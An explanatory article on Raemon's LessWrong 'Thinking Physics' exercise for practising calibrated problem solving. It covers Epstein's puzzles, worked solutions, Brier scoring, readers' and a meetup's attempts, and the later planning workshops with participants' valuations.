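# Raemon's "Thinking Physics" exercise: practising calibrated problem solving on physics puzzles

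## What is the "Thinking Physics" exercise, and why was it devised?

The "Thinking Physics" exercise is a way to practise reasoning about confusing problems, using physics puzzles. A reader picks a multiple-choice puzzle, thinks about it until roughly 95% sure of the answer, writes down a probability for every option, and only then looks up the solution. Afterwards, the reader reviews how their thinking could have gone better. Raemon, who works on the discussion site LessWrong, posted the exercise there in 2023 as an open challenge. The puzzles come from *Thinking Physics*, a book by Lewis Carroll Epstein that needs very little mathematics. Learning some physics is a side benefit. Raemon wanted a way to practise the reasoning required for AI safety research, a field where someone can work for years without finding out whether their ideas were any good.

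Raemon is the online name of Raymond Arnold, who has been an organizer at LessWrong since 2011 and used to work at Spotify. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and human reasoning, founded LessWrong. Its users mostly discuss how to think well and how advanced AI might affect the world. By 2015 activity on the site had fallen to a fraction of its peak. A full-time team relaunched it in 2017 and, according to the EA Forum's history of the site, became Lightcone Infrastructure in 2021. Lightcone also runs the AI Alignment Forum, where researchers post technical work, and a conference campus in Berkeley. People in this community treat rationality more as a skill than a doctrine. Raemon uses "rationality training" to mean learning to notice which ways of thinking are useful, and getting better at them.

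### Epstein's book

Epstein taught at the City College of San Francisco, and his book first appeared in 1979. Open Library lists editions of *Thinking physics* with four different subtitles, including "questions with conceptual explanations" (1981) and "Practical Lessons in Critical Thinking" (2002). The book covers the material of a first physics course, from mechanics, fluids and heat to relativity and quanta, almost entirely through questions. Readers on Goodreads say there is generally one question to a page, with the answer overleaf.

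In an early puzzle, two cyclists start 20 miles apart and ride toward each other at 10 miles per hour each. A bee flies back and forth between their front wheels at 25 miles per hour, without pausing, until the bikes meet and squash it. How far does the bee fly? One way to solve this is to add up the legs of the flight. The bee reaches the oncoming bike after 20/35 of an hour, having flown 100/7 miles, and by then the gap between the bikes has shrunk to 3/7 of what it was. Each leg is therefore 3/7 as long as the one before, and the total is (100/7) ÷ (1 − 3/7) = 25 miles. Epstein's solution is to notice that the cyclists meet after exactly an hour, so the bee flies 25 miles. Both methods lead to the right option, so someone who only checks the answer won't learn that most of the work in the first was unnecessary.

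In the preface to *Thinking Physics* (Insight Press, 1995), Epstein told readers to "read a question and STOP", to close the book or even put it away, and to turn to the solution only after forming a reasoned opinion. He compared the effort to jogging and push-ups. He argued that nobody can appreciate a solution before appreciating the problem. His example was that a child who gets a hammer at three thinks nothing of it, while a child who has spent a year driving nails with a rock thinks the hammer is a marvel. He thought the most important problem in physics was perception, by which he meant forming mental pictures, separating what matters from what doesn't, and knowing what to ask oneself.

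Epstein chose most of the questions because their answers go against a first guess. This makes the book annoying to skim but very good for Raemon's purpose, since readers who think an answer is obvious are often wrong and find out within a minute. One Goodreads reviewer recommends settling on both an answer and an explanation before turning the page, because hindsight will otherwise persuade you that you knew it all along. Writing down probabilities, as Raemon's exercise requires, is a stricter version of the same precaution. Raemon kept Epstein's rule of stopping to think, but uses it to practise calibrated problem solving rather than to build the physical intuition Epstein hoped readers would gain.

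### Working without feedback

A feedback loop is a cycle of trying something, seeing how it went, and changing what one does next. An archer has a very good feedback loop because the arrow lands a second or two after the shot and the miss is visible. The loop is much worse in forecasting, where the answer may take months to arrive and then amounts to little more than yes or no.

AI alignment research, the attempt to make AI systems reliably pursue what people intend, is worse still. Raemon's *Feedbackloop-first Rationality* (2023), which explains the reasoning behind the exercise, describes a field full of arguments and counterarguments whose most respected members still disagree about which parts of the problem will be hard, what counts as progress, and even what good thinking about it looks like. Much of the dispute concerns an event that has never happened and that people may have to get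 right on the first try. Researchers in that position can't easily tell whether a year's work went well. They also can't tell whether they are becoming better thinkers, which is what bothered Raemon.

Replying to comments under the essay, Raemon described two unsatisfactory ways that people respond to this. Some drift toward machine-learning experiments with quick, clear results, where it is easier to show that they are doing something real, and neglect the harder questions. Others explore one direction for months or years and hope they turn out to have good research taste. Raemon called the second approach a lottery that many people should play if nothing better existed, but hoped to give them an alternative by training them for open-ended problems. *Rationality Research Report* (2024), a follow-up, describes the aim as more and better "X-risk thinker hours", meaning hours of good thought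 about threats to humanity's survival. The people Raemon had in mind included alignment researchers, those working on strategy and policy, and teams like Lightcone's own deciding what to build.

Raemon also had personal reasons for devising the exercise. Raemon had tried puzzle-solving exercises and had sometimes tried to use a job full of difficult questions as practice, but the latter "never gelled". After twelve years, Raemon felt somewhat better at thinking, but not overwhelmingly, obviously so. Raemon also remembered a remark by Romeo Stevens, another LessWrong user, that people who practise hard and don't improve probably have a wrong picture of what the skill consists of, and are "pulling on fake levers". If that is right, failure to improve is useful information, provided one can notice it.

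### The quantum gravity assignment

The ambition behind the exercise comes from Yudkowsky's short story *Class Project*. A teacher named Jeffreyssai tells five students that matching Einstein would be a poor showing, since Einstein took ten years over general relativity. He gives them one month to produce the correct theory of quantum gravity, which would unite general relativity and quantum mechanics. After some protest, one student takes charge and has everyone write down approaches alone for five minutes, then collects each person's best idea and forbids criticism until all have spoken. Brennan, who can think of nothing clever, asks the obvious question of why the "energy" in the equations of quantum mechanics should be the same quantity as the "energy" that curves spacetime. The others decide that this is a real question, and the story ends as someone says they have an idea.

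The students never deliver a theory, and a story would not be evidence that anyone could. Raemon used the story as a standard to aspire to. If people trained in rationality aren't solving difficult open problems faster than ordinary science does, their training is probably incomplete. When a reader asked whether rationality alone could be enough to solve a problem like quantum gravity, Raemon answered that it would usually take expertise in the subject too, and that it was still uncertain whether this was possible at all.

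The puzzles are a much smaller version of the assignment. Like the students, someone who has never studied thermal expansion must invent a bit of theory unaided to work out what happens to the hole in a heated iron ring. Unlike the assignment, the puzzles come with Epstein's printed answers.

### Five elements and three loops

Raemon's name for the wider approach is feedbackloop-first rationality. It has five elements:

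1. Deliberate practice, which is effortful practice at the edge of one's ability, with clear feedback and a specific skill to improve. A violinist who slowly replays the four bars that keep going wrong is doing it; one who runs through favourite pieces is not. Raemon wanted hard exercises from a variety of fields, with clear-cut answers or a score to push up.
2. Metacognition, or noticing and steering one's own thinking, here mainly by reviewing how one solved a problem. In another of Epstein's puzzles a man on a 15-minute walk throws a stick for his dog, and the question is which way to throw it to keep the dog running for the longest time. The direction makes no difference, because the walk lasts 15 minutes regardless. A reader who chose "behind him" was probably working out the longest distance, and could take away a habit of checking which quantity the question is about.
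3. A better practice loop. Having done some exercises, one looks for others, or designs them, that lie closer to one's real goals. They should still show plainly whether one succeeded, and they should still have something left to teach.
4. A better real-life loop. One works out where in one's job poor reasoning is the bottleneck, and how to review one's thinking there, even though results come late and are hard to read.
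5. "Illegible goodness", Raemon's phrase for trying things that seem vaguely helpful without being able to say why. Raemon thought earlier rationality training had leaned on this too heavily, but didn't want to drop it.

The third and fourth elements set the approach apart from simply doing a lot of puzzles. Raemon wrote in large letters in the essay, "The feedback loop is the primary product", and meant it fairly literally. The main aim is for people to gain a dependable way to tell whether their thinking is improving, though right answers and the lessons drawn from them are also welcome. *Raemon's Deliberate ("Purposeful?") Practice Club*, a post from later in 2023, similarly treats practice as a skill. Its list starts with noticing that a missing skill is holding up one's goals, and includes noticing when the practice isn't working.

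Raemon worked on the physics puzzles in three nested loops. In the innermost loop, Raemon solved a puzzle, reviewed the attempt, and chose the next puzzle based partly on how much it was likely to teach. The grade depended partly on getting the answer right but mostly on learning something new about how to think.

That is an odd way to mark a physics problem, and its weakness is that anyone can feel they have learned something from a puzzle, whether or not they have. In the second loop, solvers check that feeling by asking whether they are getting better at Epstein's puzzles. If they keep having insights but their scores don't improve, the insights were probably no good.

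Part of getting better at problem solving is calibration, the match between stated confidence and how often one is right. Someone who answers twenty puzzles at 95% confidence should miss about one. If they miss six, they are overconfident, however good their physics is. It takes many puzzles to see this, since even a perfectly calibrated person will sometimes miss an answer given at 95%.

The purpose of the whole scheme lies in its outermost loop, in which people check whether their real work is improving and consider which other exercises would help with it. This loop depends on transfer, meaning improvement at one kind of task caused by practice at another. Learning Spanish helps with Italian because the two languages have so much in common. Getting from puzzles about steam locomotives to alignment research would be "far" transfer, between tasks that share very little. It is also hard to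 tell whether one's research has improved, which is the same lack of clear feedback that Raemon set out to fix. The inner loops give quick, clear feedback, but only on physics puzzles. Raemon's essay sketches an experiment to test whether the gains carry over.

### From concrete to fuzzy

Raemon placed possible exercises on a scale. At one end are concrete tasks where success is clear but the connection to anything important is weak. At the other, fuzzier end are the things one cares about, where success is hard to define. Memorising a list of cognitive biases and playing a trivia calibration game are both near the concrete end. Raemon put the physics puzzles a little further along, at "maybe slot 3", still many steps from a day job designing forum software to help with intellectual progress or existential risk. On the index page of the *Feedbackloop-first Rationality* series, the example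 from the fuzzy end is learning to make calibrated predictions about how one's own plans will turn out. The predictions should be "cruxy", meaning they concern facts that would change one's choice of plan if they turned out differently.

Raemon thought earlier groups had started with broad goals that were hard to measure. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning, wanted to produce formidable, clear-thinking people. It judged its progress by whether participants understood and valued the workshops, and whether they later did impressive things. Leverage Research wanted to solve psychology as part of a plan for large-scale social change, but found it hard to know what goes on in anyone's head and turned to training people in introspection. In Raemon's view, both groups made their aims only as concrete as they had to, because they feared that chasing a measurable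 target would make them lose sight of the real one. This is only Raemon's impression, though a friendly one, since Raemon still uses techniques from both groups. Unsatisfied with their results, Raemon planned to start with a concrete task instead, mastering Epstein's puzzles as proof of being able to "get good at anything at all".

Raemon soon relaxed this reversal, because people at the early trial workshops had only a few days, rather than months, and wanted to know how the exercises related to their jobs. Raemon began asking them which skills they most wished they had at work and what exercises might train those skills. By the time of the essay, Raemon advised working from both ends, hoping the exercises would eventually meet in the middle.

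This reasoning isn't specific to Epstein's book. Raemon chose it because it was easily available and practice could begin right away, and said that a good outcome would include finding a better introductory loop. In replies to commenters, Raemon went further, calling puzzles of this kind inadequate and saying that if six months of work hadn't produced a much better set of exercises, the project would count as failing and Raemon would probably give it up.

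## How is the exercise done, and what happened to people who tried it?

Raemon tells solvers to open *Thinking Physics* at a random page, favouring the front of the book, and keep the puzzle if it looks "difficult but not impossible". Solvers who already know the answer should still try to explain it, then check quickly. Those who get stuck should spend at least ten minutes on the puzzle before switching, though Raemon usually found 40 minutes worthwhile even without progress. Raemon suggests starting with "Steam Locomotive", "Cold Bath", "Rare Air" or "The Expansion of Nothing", because early testers learned something from them.

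A puzzle takes about an hour by default: 20 minutes thinking alone, 20 minutes working with a partner, and 20 minutes discussing how to have solved it better. However, in comments under Raemon's *"Fractal Strategy" workshop report* (2024), Raemon said that people normally get unlimited time, since the exercise isn't about rushing. Participants may not use the internet or get any help, except from a partner who has also just started the puzzle.

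Solvers record their probabilities in Fatebook, an online tool for storing predictions and scoring them later, or in something similar. Without a number, people tend to have only a vague feeling that an answer is "probably right", which never clearly turns out wrong. Giving every option a probability also makes mistakes more informative. Suppose someone gives A 70%, B 25% and C 5%, and the answer is C. Their first and second choices were both wrong, which suggests that they misunderstood the whole situation. If they had recorded only the 70%, they couldn't tell this from a case where B was correct.

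Raemon got the 95% target from a friend and treats reaching it as a rough sign that no specific confusion is left, only the general worry of having missed something. *Reflections on the Metastrategies Workshop*, by someone who had also done the exercise alone, draws a similar distinction between fuzzy and crisp understanding. A fuzzy idea of why something is true could turn out wrong without much else changing, while a crisp one could be wrong only if something were very wrong with the world.

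Raemon had set hard science questions under the same rule, and a commenter on the workshop report doubted that beginners who felt 95% sure of their answers would be wrong only 5% of the time. Raemon agreed that this was difficult, but thought that practising calibration on other material beforehand wouldn't help much. The 95% threshold is mainly a rule for when to stop thinking, meant to keep people from settling for an answer that is only fairly close. Solvers can check from their record whether they are right 95% of the time when they feel that sure.

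In the review, solvers list as many lessons about thinking as they can. Some will be strategies, such as simplifying the problem. Others may be physical ("I got tired and needed to take a break") or psychological, such as noticing that part of the problem was oddly unpleasant to think about. Raemon asked people to post these lessons behind spoiler tags, rather than their solutions, and to say whether each puzzle was a good exercise.

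The post sets three challenges of increasing difficulty:

1. Solve three puzzles and learn from them.
2. Design a training plan and get significantly better. Raemon suggested that people who can't yet solve the puzzles reliably aim for five random ones in a row, without help or mistakes. Those who can should aim for speed, with ten in a row and at most one wrong.
3. Write a general method for solving the puzzles, one that would have helped your past self. It may include guesses about how Epstein thinks, because the task is to solve *Thinking Physics* and not physics.

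As a bonus, Raemon invited people to find exercises as different as possible from Epstein's that would still be useful to a researcher.

### "The Expansion of Nothing"

One example puzzle is whether the hole in the middle of an iron ring grows, shrinks or stays the same size when the ring is heated evenly. The hole grows, though a solver might expect it to shrink because iron expands in all directions and some of it should expand into the hole.

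A LessWrong user who took up the first challenge began instead with a solid iron disc, and imagined drawing a circle on it where the hole would be. When the disc heats up, every distance on it grows in the same proportion, as in an enlarged photograph, so the circle grows too. If the disc is cut along the circle before heating, the inner piece grows exactly as much as it would have inside the disc. The two parts of the uncut disc therefore don't push or pull on each other, and separating them doesn't change the size of either. The hole must still fit the inner piece, so it grows too. Iron lengthens by about 12 millionths of its length per degree Celsius, so a 10-centimetre hole widens by about 0.12 millimetres when the iron is heated by 100 degrees.

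The user then asked why the hole in the ring doesn't shrink when heated, since heating two rods that point at each other across a gap narrows the gap if their far ends can't move. The ring is a single piece, so heating magnifies it, and any point can be treated as the centre. The two rods expand from separate centres, and the result depends on where those centres are. Epstein's printed answer doesn't explain this. The user still found the puzzle annoying, partly because few everyday objects are free to expand evenly. Raemon considered writing a sequel with rings of water, jelly and concrete, but didn't know whether any material would give a different answer.

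Raemon's post contains no scoring formula, but a common one is the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between each option's stated probability and its true value (1 for the right option, 0 for the others). Lower scores are better. A solver who gives "grow" 80% and the other two options 10% each scores 0.2² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.06, because the hole does grow. If one of the 10% options had been right, the score would have been 0.8² + 0.9² + 0.1² = 1.46. Someone with no idea, who gives each option a third, scores 0.67 whatever the answer is.

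Solvers get the best expected score by reporting their true confidence. If a solver's favourite answers are right 80% of the time, forecasts of 80/10/10 will average 0.8 × 0.06 + 0.2 × 1.46 = 0.34. If they claim 98/1/1 every time, the average worsens to about 0.39, because each wrong answer scores 1.94.

### Attempts by readers and a meetup group

The user with the drawn circle also tried "Steam Locomotive" and "Poof and Foop", and got all three right. "Steam Locomotive" compares an engine with large driving wheels to one with more, smaller wheels. The user first noticed that a large wheel carries the train further with each turn, then got distracted by sports cars and trucks, which are a poor comparison because they have gears. After working through the forces, the user was 95% sure that small wheels give more pull and large ones a higher top speed.

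Epstein's solution is shorter. The same piston makes the same motion in each cycle, so it does the same work. If smaller wheels take the train half as far per cycle, the average pull must therefore be twice as strong. The user had considered this argument but hadn't trusted it, wondering whether the engine might do less work. Their answer was right, but the review showed that they had missed the step that rules this out.

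In "Poof and Foop", a punctured can of compressed air shoots off through a vacuum, and the question is what happens to an empty can punctured in air. The empty can ends up at rest, although by symmetry it seems that it should shoot off the other way. It is pushed at first because air enters at the hole instead of pressing on the wall there, but that air then hits the far wall from inside and cancels the initial push. The user concluded that a problem shouldn't count as solved until one can say exactly why the tempting wrong answer fails.

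The exercise went less smoothly at a rationality meetup, where the organizer gave five people who knew mechanics four puzzles in about 90 minutes. They thought alone for five minutes, recorded their first probabilities and then discussed them. They disagreed strongly every time. On two puzzles, the group's physicist was more than 90% sure of a wrong answer. Even if the physicist was that confident about all four, someone who is right 90% of the time would miss two or more only about 5% of the time. This looks like overconfidence, though the organizer presumably mentioned the physicist because the misses were striking.

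On "Rare Air", the last and hardest puzzle, everyone agreed on a wrong answer by the end of the discussion. The organizer traced the mistake to the group's definition of pressure as the number of particles per volume times their speed. Pressure depends on the square of the speed, because faster particles hit the walls both more often and harder. The organizer concluded that people weren't checking their models against situations they already understood. They could have considered a sealed container of gas, where doubling the absolute temperature doubles the pressure but raises the particles' typical speed by only 41%. The group's formula would wrongly predict that the pressure also rises by only 41%.

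The meetup used a much shorter version of the exercise, with 90 minutes for four puzzles, or under 23 minutes each. The organizer cut the review to three minutes of silent reflection on the early puzzles because people seemed unenthusiastic. The organizer had already solved the puzzles and stayed out of the discussion to avoid giving anything away, but later regretted this, thinking that joining in would have made people try harder. "Rare Air" got everyone involved, and some people asked to do the exercise again at the next meetup. The meetup shows that a few confident, well-informed people can talk each other into a mistake, but it is weak evidence about how Raemon's full hour would work.

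### The right answer or Epstein's answer?

Another user complained about "Not Far", one of the first puzzles in the book. It shows a graph of an object's speed over time, with what look like three squares of area above the axis and three below, and asks how far from its starting point the object ended up. The options are (a) that nobody can tell, because the graph has no numerical scale, (b) that it ended where it started, and (c) that it ended somewhere else, but one can't tell where. The user assigned these probabilities of 90%, 8% and 2%. Epstein's answer is (b), so the user's Brier score was a very poor 1.66.

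The user felt "robbed". Nothing on the graph guaranteed that the squares were equal, and the user still believed that (a) was correct. The user had allowed 8% for the chance that Epstein only wanted to teach that forward and backward motion cancel out. The user had been forecasting both the correct answer and the answer Epstein considered correct, and resented having to think about the second.

Raemon had picked (b) because the squares seemed deliberately drawn to look regular. Raemon didn't think there was an objective answer, since unlabelled graphs are only sometimes misleading. But 8% was too low, and about 50% would have been reasonable. An even split between (a) and (b) would have scored 0.5.

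More broadly, Raemon advised people to accept that they are partly guessing what the author meant, as they also must when a colleague gives them a vaguely worded task. They should assign a separate probability to each thing they are unsure about, such as what pressure is and what Epstein means by "pressure".

Epstein has the stronger case on the physics. If the squares are equal and the axes are evenly spaced, the distances cancel whatever the units are, so the missing numbers don't matter. The user's better point was that the squares might not be equal. Still, there is a real flaw in using the book to measure calibration, because a low score can come from bad physics, overconfidence or misreading the author. Raemon made some use of this by trying to predict which concept each puzzle was meant to teach. The aim was to come up with several explanations, including Epstein's, to test for real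 understanding of the situation.

### Puzzles that readers wrote

Some people went on to write their own puzzles. *5 Physics Problems* (2024), by Muireall and DaemonicSigil, starts with Epstein's puzzle about a smeared-out sun and moves on to original ones. Another set, posted on LessWrong by someone inspired by the exercise, assumes undergraduate physics and deals with noise and measurement. In one of its puzzles, a particle in a fluid changes direction about every millisecond, and an experimenter estimates its speed from pairs of photographs. Photographs taken 10 milliseconds apart give a lower speed than ones taken 0.1 milliseconds apart, because much of the particle's back-and-forth motion cancels out over the longer interval.

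A harder puzzle concerns a molecular switch that closes by accident if random thermal motion bends it too far. At any given instant, the chance of this is one in a billion, or 10⁻⁹. Solvers had to estimate the chance of it happening within one nanosecond, during which the motion gets about ten fresh starts. One solver answered about 10⁻⁸, ten times the chance at an instant, and was "pretty sure" that the option above 10⁻⁷ was wrong, but that option was correct. A molecule that isn't bent too far now may be moving fast enough to bend too far a moment later, so the solver has to count the whole swing and not just the present position.

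The solver then calculated the size of this effect. If the limit is *a* standard deviations from the resting position, the chance of being past it at a given instant is about e^(−a²/2) / (a√(2π)), while the chance of a swing that reaches it is e^(−a²/2). The second is larger by a factor of a√(2π). Here *a* is 6, so the factor is about 15. Ten starts, each with a chance of 15 × 10⁻⁹, give a total of 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. The solver had thought of this effect before answering but dismissed it as a constant factor too small to matter.

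### Raemon's two weeks

Raemon made the most sustained attempt. In *Feedback-loops, Deliberate Practice, and Transfer Learning* (2023), a LessWrong dialogue with Bird Concept, Raemon dates the idea to April 2021. The original plan was a camp where people would solve Epstein's puzzles all day and then do the same in two very different fields. Lightcone was busy with other work for two years. When Raemon wrote the idea up, friends complained that Raemon had never tried it. Raemon and a colleague then spent a day on it and didn't learn very much, so Raemon set aside two weeks.

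Raemon took about 40 hours over those two weeks to get noticeably better at the puzzles, managing only a few hours a day and ending each day exhausted. Raemon first planned to allow at least a full day for every puzzle, but soon separated training from testing. To learn quickly in training, Raemon worked with partners and looked up answers sooner. In testing, Raemon worked alone and sometimes spent more than a day on one puzzle. Raemon was also running meetups and workshops, where much of the effort went into making sure other people had a good time. In hindsight, Raemon advised practising with a few friends instead.

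Raemon aimed to get all five test puzzles right and got four. Raemon knew what had gone wrong with the fifth. Tired and with the two weeks nearly over, Raemon had answered while part of the problem was still confusing, which was too early under the exercise's own rule. Raemon had expected to need six to eight weeks to become significantly better, and felt that two had been enough for that, but not for 95% accuracy.

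Raemon also thought the practice taught a way to handle overwhelm, the feeling of having to track more parts of a problem than one can hold in mind. The method was to write everything down and keep a running model of the problem on paper. Raemon had first noticed this skill while reading machine-learning papers, so probably practised it on the puzzles rather than learning it from them. Raemon thought the exercise was worth a couple of days, but wouldn't have spent more than a couple of weeks on it.

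### How much can five puzzles show?

Four out of five is a score from a very small sample, and the standard 95% confidence interval for the true accuracy runs from about 28% to 99%. Someone who gets half of such puzzles right would score four or better about 19% of the time. Raemon also had no comparable score from before the training, so even a precise figure couldn't have shown how much Raemon improved. Raemon's belief in the improvement may well be correct, but it rests on how the practice felt.

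The targets in the second challenge have the same difficulty. A solver who is right 80% of the time has a one-in-three chance of getting five in a row, and one who is right 95% of the time will fail almost a quarter of the time. Longer tests separate the two much better:

| Target | Chance of passing if right 80% of the time | Chance of passing if right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Five out of five | 33% | 77% |
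| At least nine out of ten | 38% | 91% |
| At least 19 out of 20 | 7% | 74% |

Repeated attempts make the first target even weaker. Someone with an 80% chance of solving each puzzle who tries three separate sets of five has a 70% chance of a perfect score on at least one set.

Raemon had considered a test of 20 puzzles with one mistake allowed, but at a day or more per puzzle it would have taken longer than the training. A commenter suggested testing people daily with five puzzles in 50 minutes. This would produce numbers quickly, but it would use up the book and reward fast answers. Raemon thought unlimited time was the better test for people who plan to spend years on open-ended research. Raemon also wished someone had measured how long the puzzles usually take. If an average undergraduate needed two hours for a puzzle, a solver could set a two-hour timer and submit their best answer when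 it rang, instead of spending days double-checking.

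## What workshops grew out of it, and what did participants report?

Raemon first taught the exercise at small test sessions in the summer of 2023. Over the next year and a half, those sessions turned into a short course on making plans, with the physics puzzles as one of several exercises. Most of the evidence about the course comes from participants' own estimates of what it was worth to them.

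Raemon's original idea was a school where people would train full time for one to twelve weeks. Some of the testers were more interested in a club, and a LessWrong user pointed out that few people can take a month off work. Raemon thought it was too early to spread the skills widely, because nobody yet knew exactly which ones were worth spreading, but still started a practice club later that year.

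### The practice club

Club members chose a skill, worked out how to practise it, and kept notes, some in an open journal on LessWrong. Raemon mainly wanted to get better at choosing projects for Lightcone and to find out whether deliberate practice works for research. One member thought "deliberate" was the wrong word. The psychologist K. Anders Ericsson used "deliberate practice" for training methods that earlier experts had already shown to work, and "purposeful practice" for equally focused effort without a proven method. Nobody has a proven method for training research judgement, so the club's practice was purposeful at best.

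Raemon also spent a month practising Downwell, a fast video game about falling down a well full of monsters. The goal was to finish the first stage in hard mode without getting hurt. Raemon watched recordings in slow motion, noted the cause of each injury, studied expert players and drilled individual moves. Many small skills seemed to improve, but Raemon kept taking about as much damage as before. Raemon suspected that tiredness affected the results more than the new skills did, since many sessions came at the end of the day. The month shows why Raemon wanted people to check their scores as well as their insights.

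Other members had mixed results. One took up drawing but quit with tendinitis. They had also beaten the puzzle game Snakebird without hints, but got stuck about halfway through a harder game, where their old techniques only partly worked. With a friend's help, they noticed that they kept starting with moves they thought they "had to" make, which were often wrong. They used that lesson to get through about five more levels.

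Another member, a coach named Lynette, once checked in with clients a year after working with them. Most found it hard to remember what they had worked on, let alone which parts had lasted. Lynette wasn't sure whether little had changed or whether people are bad at remembering what changed their minds. Either would be a problem for anyone who asks workshop participants months later what they gained.

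### Why Raemon turned to planning

In early 2024 Raemon spent six weeks working out how to build a training programme. MATS, which pairs new alignment researchers with mentors, was running at Lightcone's campus, and its scholars seemed a good audience. Raemon gave a one-day "Basic Metacognition" workshop based on the physics exercise, then worked individually with three of the scholars on a planning exercise. Raemon hoped future scholars would start with a "cognitive boot camp" of one week to three months.

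A colleague objected that deep habits of mind are very hard to teach, that MATS didn't select its scholars strictly enough to make teaching all of them promising, and that a three-month course might take a year or two to develop. The colleague thought it better to teach one important skill that many people lacked. Raemon disagreed, but reasoned that anyone who believed planning could be taught should be able to find a better plan. After an hour's thought, Raemon had several, including helping established researchers with specific weaknesses, hiring assistants to keep researchers focused, offering weekly coaching, and looking for skills people could learn quickly.

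Raemon's own experience supported this. Raemon had needed 40 exhausting hours to improve at the physics puzzles and 30 to 50 hours to improve at a video game. The practice also used up the best hours of the day, which Raemon needed for work. In *Rationality Research Report*, Raemon still thought that people undervalue deliberate practice because it is unpleasant, but asked whether some skills might "just click" within days and give people a major advantage.

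Raemon settled on the goal of making plans ten times better than one's current ones. An improvement that large is plausible because some plans achieve nothing, and a researcher who spends years on the wrong question could gain a lot by switching. Raemon thought a capable person could learn to plan better in about a week and would find the skill useful immediately. CFAR's workshops had offered many separate techniques in the hope that each person would find one to three that helped. Raemon wanted to teach a few closely related skills instead, and follow the course with weekly sessions for six to twelve months.

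A commenter who had taught decision theory doubted that such plans usually exist. Flying to work by helicopter would be faster than driving, but driving is still better once you count the cost. The commenter thought most ordinary plans are like this because many people have already improved them, so someone who keeps looking for a brilliant alternative would often do better to start work. Raemon replied that the training was for people with ambitious goals in areas without well-established methods. That is a reasonable answer for alignment research, but it means the course is much less useful to everyone else.

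### The exercises that joined the physics puzzles

Raemon looked for exercises of about three hours that were as different from each other as possible, so that participants would practise finding an approach rather than learn one kind of puzzle. Between exercises, participants would apply these skills to their own plans. One trial exercise was to find a bug in a small program without running it. The exercises below became more central to the workshops.

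In the puzzle game "Baba Is You", the rules of each level are written on the board in blocks that the player can push around. If the blocks read "wall is stop", walls are solid, but pushing one of the words out of line lets the player walk through them. People normally learn how a level works by experimenting. In Raemon's version, they may only look at the level until they have written a complete plan. The worksheet tells them to imagine that every move costs $5,000 and takes a week of research time.

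Participants spend ten minutes writing down what they notice and what they are unsure about, with at least two hypotheses for each uncertainty. They then write a plan, aiming for 95% confidence, and estimate how likely each step is to go as expected. These estimates often reveal a problem with the plan as a whole. If ten steps each have an independent 95% chance of working, they will all work only about 60% of the time. Participants also estimate how likely they are to meet something they hadn't considered. After carrying out the plan, they look for clues that could have warned them of any surprises. The exercise trains people to notice where a plan depends on guesses, which matters most when experiments are expensive.

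GPQA is a set of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, hard enough that a chemist can't reliably answer the physics or biology ones within half an hour, even with a search engine. Participants work on a question until they are 95% sure of their answer, as they do with Epstein's puzzles. Unlike those puzzles, GPQA questions usually require them to learn some of the subject first, so they also practise orienting themselves in an unfamiliar field.

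**"How could I have thought that faster?"** is a more focused version of the review that follows a physics puzzle. The solver goes back through the attempt, looks for the earliest point at which they could have had the key idea, and asks what would have prompted it. For example, the reader who solved "Steam Locomotive" the long way could return to the moment when Epstein's shorter argument came up and ask what would have settled their doubts about it. People can do this much better if they wrote down their thoughts during the attempt, which Raemon's workshops also taught. Raemon later added a five-minute version for daily use.

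**Brainstorming strategies when stuck.** In what Raemon calls "metastrategic brainstorming", people who are stuck list ways of approaching the problem rather than solutions to it. The list might include breaking the problem into parts, trying to prove that their favourite idea can't work, or taking a nap. Raemon gives few examples at first, because the skill is to invent a strategy when no familiar one fits. It was the only skill that everyone at the later workshops had to try at least twice.

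**Predictions about one's own plans.** A prediction about a plan is useful if the answer could change the decision, but the easiest predictions to make often couldn't. Suppose a researcher is deciding whether to build a new tool. "The old tool will slow me down by an hour in at least five of my next ten experiments" is a better prediction than "I'll finish the new tool by June", which is simple to check but doesn't matter if nobody needs the tool. Raemon found that most of the immediate benefit comes from finding the right question, since people who ask what failure would look like sometimes realise that they already expect it. Attaching probabilities helps more in the long run, by showing people how far to trust their intuitions about their own work.

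*Raemon's Shortform* describes the aim as becoming fluent enough to make such a prediction in the middle of a train of thought and then carry on, which is a lot to ask of a short course. Raemon had practised on and off since 2020, but felt skilled enough for it to make a difference only three weeks before the first full workshop.

### Four days of "Fractal Strategy"

Raemon held that workshop in spring 2024 with Eli Tyre, a paid collaborator. The name "Fractal Strategy" refers to asking the same questions about plans of every size: what the goal is, what the alternatives are, which facts would decide between them, and whether there is an easy way to find out. Two weeks before the workshop, for example, Raemon realised that some basic questions about what to teach were more urgent than the obvious next task of drawing up a timetable, which could wait until the last minute.

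Participants sent in their current plans before the workshop. They spent the first day on puzzles and the second on their long-term plans, writing up at least two that seemed compelling. On the third day they chose their own exercises in the morning, then did real work on their second-favourite plan so that it would feel like a genuine option. They spent the last day planning the following week and deciding which habits to keep. The only part Raemon wanted to drop was an exercise in making rough calculations while playing a video game about slot machines.

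Nine people came, and two dropped out partway. Raemon asked them to rate how worthwhile the workshop was compared with what they could otherwise have been doing, on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant about the same. Eight people answered, giving an average of 5.5, and nobody scored it below 4. Even if the ninth had given it a 1, the average would still have been 5.

Raemon also asked participants for the most they would have paid for the workshop, which cost $200. The average was about $800, but *"Fractal Strategy" workshop report* lists only six answers, ranging from about $300 to $1,500 or more. If the other three participants would have paid nothing, the average falls to about $550. Raemon noticed that those who gave high figures tended to be at a stage of life where their planning was obviously holding them back.

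The workshop did less well at its main purpose, and nobody made a major change to a long-term plan. Two people said they basically no longer had a concrete plan and had spent much of the time on how they should make one. Another kept the old plan as a possible step in a new one, and another realised they badly needed a vacation. Raemon had wanted results good enough to see at a glance on a graph, and acknowledged that these weren't. Four days may have been too short, since Raemon had needed about three weeks to change plans significantly with the same techniques.

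For most participants, the skills also didn't combine into a single method. Raemon had thought of the "fractal" framework only the day before and was still working out how to explain it. The participant Raemon considered the most experienced planner benefited anyway, by practising the skills they themselves thought most important. This was close to Raemon's original idea for the training.

### What the valuations are worth

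Six months later, Raemon asked again what the workshop had been worth. *The Cognitive Bootcamp Agreement*, which Raemon wrote in 2024 for people considering a later workshop, describes five people who changed their answers:

| At the workshop | Six months later | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| $400 | $2,000 | Made an important change of plan afterwards |
| $400 | $2,000 | Had an insight that still seemed important |
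| $1,500 | $2,000 | Changed plans at the workshop, and the lessons had sunk in |
| $300 | About $200 | Went by gut feeling, but thought it might be worth $0 or $1,000 |
| $1,500 | $0 | Had been too burned out to benefit, and may have been harmed |

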